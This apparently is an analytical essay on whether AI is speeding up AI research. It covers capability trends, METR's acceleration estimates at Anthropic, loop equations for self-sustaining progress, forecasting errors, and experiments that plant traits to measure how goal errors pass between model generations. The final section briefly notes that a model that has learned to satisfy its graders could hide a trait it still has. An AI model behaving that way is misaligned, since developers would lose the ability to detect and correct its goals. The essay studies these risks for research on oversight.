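The counterpart to the observed warming is the growth of overall AI capability. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Growth of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score of 137 would have produced a score of 167 by then, so the new model was about half a year ahead of the trend, although a single score can be wrong by several points.

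Progress also accelerated in 2024, well before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI estimates that the top score began to rise 90 percent faster around April of that year, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new method can improve very quickly while laboratories increase their spending on it from a low level. The post *METR Time Horizons*, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, predicts that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets. If feedback had caused the acceleration, there would be no reason to expect a slowdown at that point.

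The loop equation shows why the trend alone can't identify the cause of faster progress. Suppose r is 1.2, outside input doubles every year and AI does none of the research, so software efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year. Progress would become twice as fast if outside input started doubling twice a year, or if outside input kept its old pace and s rose to 0.42. The feedback factor is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but the trend is the same. A later cut in spending would not easily distinguish them either, because halving the growth of outside input would eventually halve the rate of progress in both cases. Researchers therefore have to measure the staff and computers that make up the outside input.

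METR had access to such data at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

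Outsiders can't check that guess. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. Unreleased models also affected the result. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased ones are not.

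Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. He calculates that counting this extra computing separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under Greenblatt's rule, computing that grows in proportion to AI's boost to labour supplies 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

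Whether that computing counts as feedback depends on whether the question is about total feedback or feedback through software alone. If AI's usefulness prompted the purchase, the computing is part of the slower economic loop and adds to the total. A limit on computers would stop that loop, but a loop that ran on software alone would continue. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict computing for research.

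The index may also be a poor measure of the abilities that matter for research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the index's two top-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How soon could anyone detect a loop that sustains itself?

Suppose that AI does all the research and that laboratories stop adding people and computers. Progress now depends only on how good the software already is. If A is the level of software efficiency compared with its level at the start,

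growth rate ∝ A^(r − 1)

Each doubling of efficiency makes growth 15 percent faster if r is 1.2, because 2^0.2 is 1.15, and 13 percent slower if r is 0.8. After ten doublings, growth is four times as fast as at the start in the first case and a quarter as fast in the second. The table assumes that efficiency initially doubles twice a year.

| Years since full automation | Doublings so far, r = 1.2 | Doublings so far, r = 0.8 | Doublings per year, r = 1.2 | Doublings per year, r = 0.8 |
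|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 4.4 | 11.9 | 1.1 |

After six months, software is only about 10 percent more efficient in the first case than in the second. Measurements are far too imprecise to detect this, since the estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli pooled differ by much more than that. After one year the difference is a factor of 1.5, which careful measurement might detect. But an observer unsure of the starting rate could still be misled, because a loop with an r of 0.8 that started at 2.8 doublings a year would have raised efficiency just as much by then as one with an r of 1.2 that started at 2.

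The early data from the two loops look alike, as they do for two planets with different climate sensitivities. After two years the difference is more than sixfold and obvious. But by then the faster loop is producing 4.5 doublings a year, and the formula gives infinite efficiency about 19 months later. Some limit would stop the real loop before that, but people would have little time left to respond.

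The transition to full automation makes it harder to tell whether r is above 1, because progress speeds up during the transition either way. If r is 0.8, raising s from 0.5 to 1 triples the gain, from 1.7 to 5. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate in that case, but while s is rising it looks much like the start of an explosion. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is therefore evidence that r·s has risen, but only weak evidence about whether r is above 1.

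Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will consider the threshold met when overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. With errors this large, nobody can tell to within a few months when progress passes a factor of 2, so a threshold set there gives little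 warning.

Experiments could help researchers estimate r and s without waiting for the trend. A laboratory could give some teams many more AI researchers but the same amount of computing, and measure how much more progress they make. It could also have some teams work with AI that is six months old. Any extra progress by the teams with newer AI would show how much of the recent improvement feeds back into research. Either experiment would separate the effect of feedback from that of spending, which the trend can't do, but a few projects would be a small sample, and teams would resist using the older AI.

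### Do the lines of evidence agree?

Estimates of researchers' productivity differ considerably depending on whether they are built up from the parts of AI research or inferred from overall progress. Cotra, who also works at METR, works backwards from the trend in overall progress. Capability depends on both software and the computing used for training. If software used to account for between half and two thirds of progress, and computing keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the pace of overall progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty. Labour is only one input to better software. If it matters as much as the computing used for experiments, AI must have multiplied labour by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that AI has multiplied labour by roughly 10.

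Kwa's estimate of how much AI multiplies researchers' output is far lower, at 2.5 to 2.8. It covers only AI's help with coding in spring 2026, and he based it on the amount of code rather than the trend in capability. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well with her estimate. This agreement is only weak support, because people have greatly overestimated such gains before and her estimate could easily be several times larger or smaller.

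The estimates also share assumptions. Kwa, Cotra and Tadepalli all combine labour and computing in the same kind of formula, with nearly equal weights, and all rely on data from one company. If labour can hardly replace computing, all three estimates are wrong. In the 2020 climate assessment, evidence from the ice age added a great deal of information because its main uncertainties had little to do with clouds or pollution. We have no comparably independent evidence about AI.

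Earlier technologies are the most obvious source of evidence. Computer chess and computer vision provide some of the estimates of r, but people did nearly all of that research, so those fields provide almost no evidence about s. Computer chips are a closer match because engineers have long used computers to design better ones. That loop produced decades of steady exponential growth, as one would expect from a feedback factor below 1 and growing investment. But computers did only the parts of the work that engineers could specify exactly, and new factories took years to build. Earlier technologies are therefore a weaker guide to AI than the Pliocene is to future climate, because the Pliocene also had oceans, clouds and ice and its climate differed from today's mostly in degree, whereas no past technology became able to take over its own development entirely.

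### Which way have forecasts been wrong?

Past forecasts can also be checked against actual progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

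Some of the errors were very large. Todd himself predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI agents at OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Forecasts of economic effects were better, as most people correctly expected little change in employment or total output.

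Todd does not attribute his errors to feedback. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent.

The errors therefore don't show that the loop is strong. They do show that forecasts that seem independent can all be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among experts is a poor reason to narrow the range. Estimates of the loop itself have recently been too low as well. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The next errors may be in the other direction, but a range that left little room above the central estimate would have failed repeatedly since 2025.

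### Measuring inherited errors in goals

To narrow the uncertainty about an AI's goals, researchers would need to measure f, the fraction of a model's error that its successor inherits. They could try to estimate it by scoring successive models on the same tests. If each generation adds the same fresh error, f is the ratio of one change in the score to the change before it. For example, if three successive models have errors of 1, 1.9 and 2.71, the changes are 0.9 and 0.81, so f is 0.9. But if the second score is 5 percent too high, the estimate falls to 0.72, and if it is 5 percent too low, the estimate rises to 1.12. A small error in one score can therefore obscure whether flaws will level off, as they do when f is below 1, or grow without limit. Developers also change their training methods between generations, which changes both f and the fresh error.

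An experiment would give a better estimate. Developers could take two copies of a model and deliberately give one of them a harmless trait of known strength, such as a preference for a certain style of code. Each copy would then help to train a successor in the usual way, including all the usual corrections. Both successors receive the same fresh error, apart from chance, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

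f = (difference between the successors)/(difference between the originals)

Continuing the experiment for several generations makes it easier to tell whether f is above or below 1. After one generation, the trait is at 90 percent of its original strength if f is 0.9 and 110 percent if f is 1.1. After five, it is at 59 or 161 percent. Repeating the experiment with a stronger trait would show whether correction weakens as errors grow, which determines whether a basin of attraction exists and how wide it is.

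The experiments by Zephaniah Roe and his colleagues resemble this, but they used small models and left out most of the correction that developers apply in practice. A realistic version would use a laboratory's normal people, tests and AI judges, and hide the planted trait from the people and judges. It should include some traits that the usual tests can detect and others they can't, because f may be much higher for the second kind. The final measurement must use tests that never influenced training. Otherwise, a model that has learned to satisfy its graders could appear to have lost a trait it still has.
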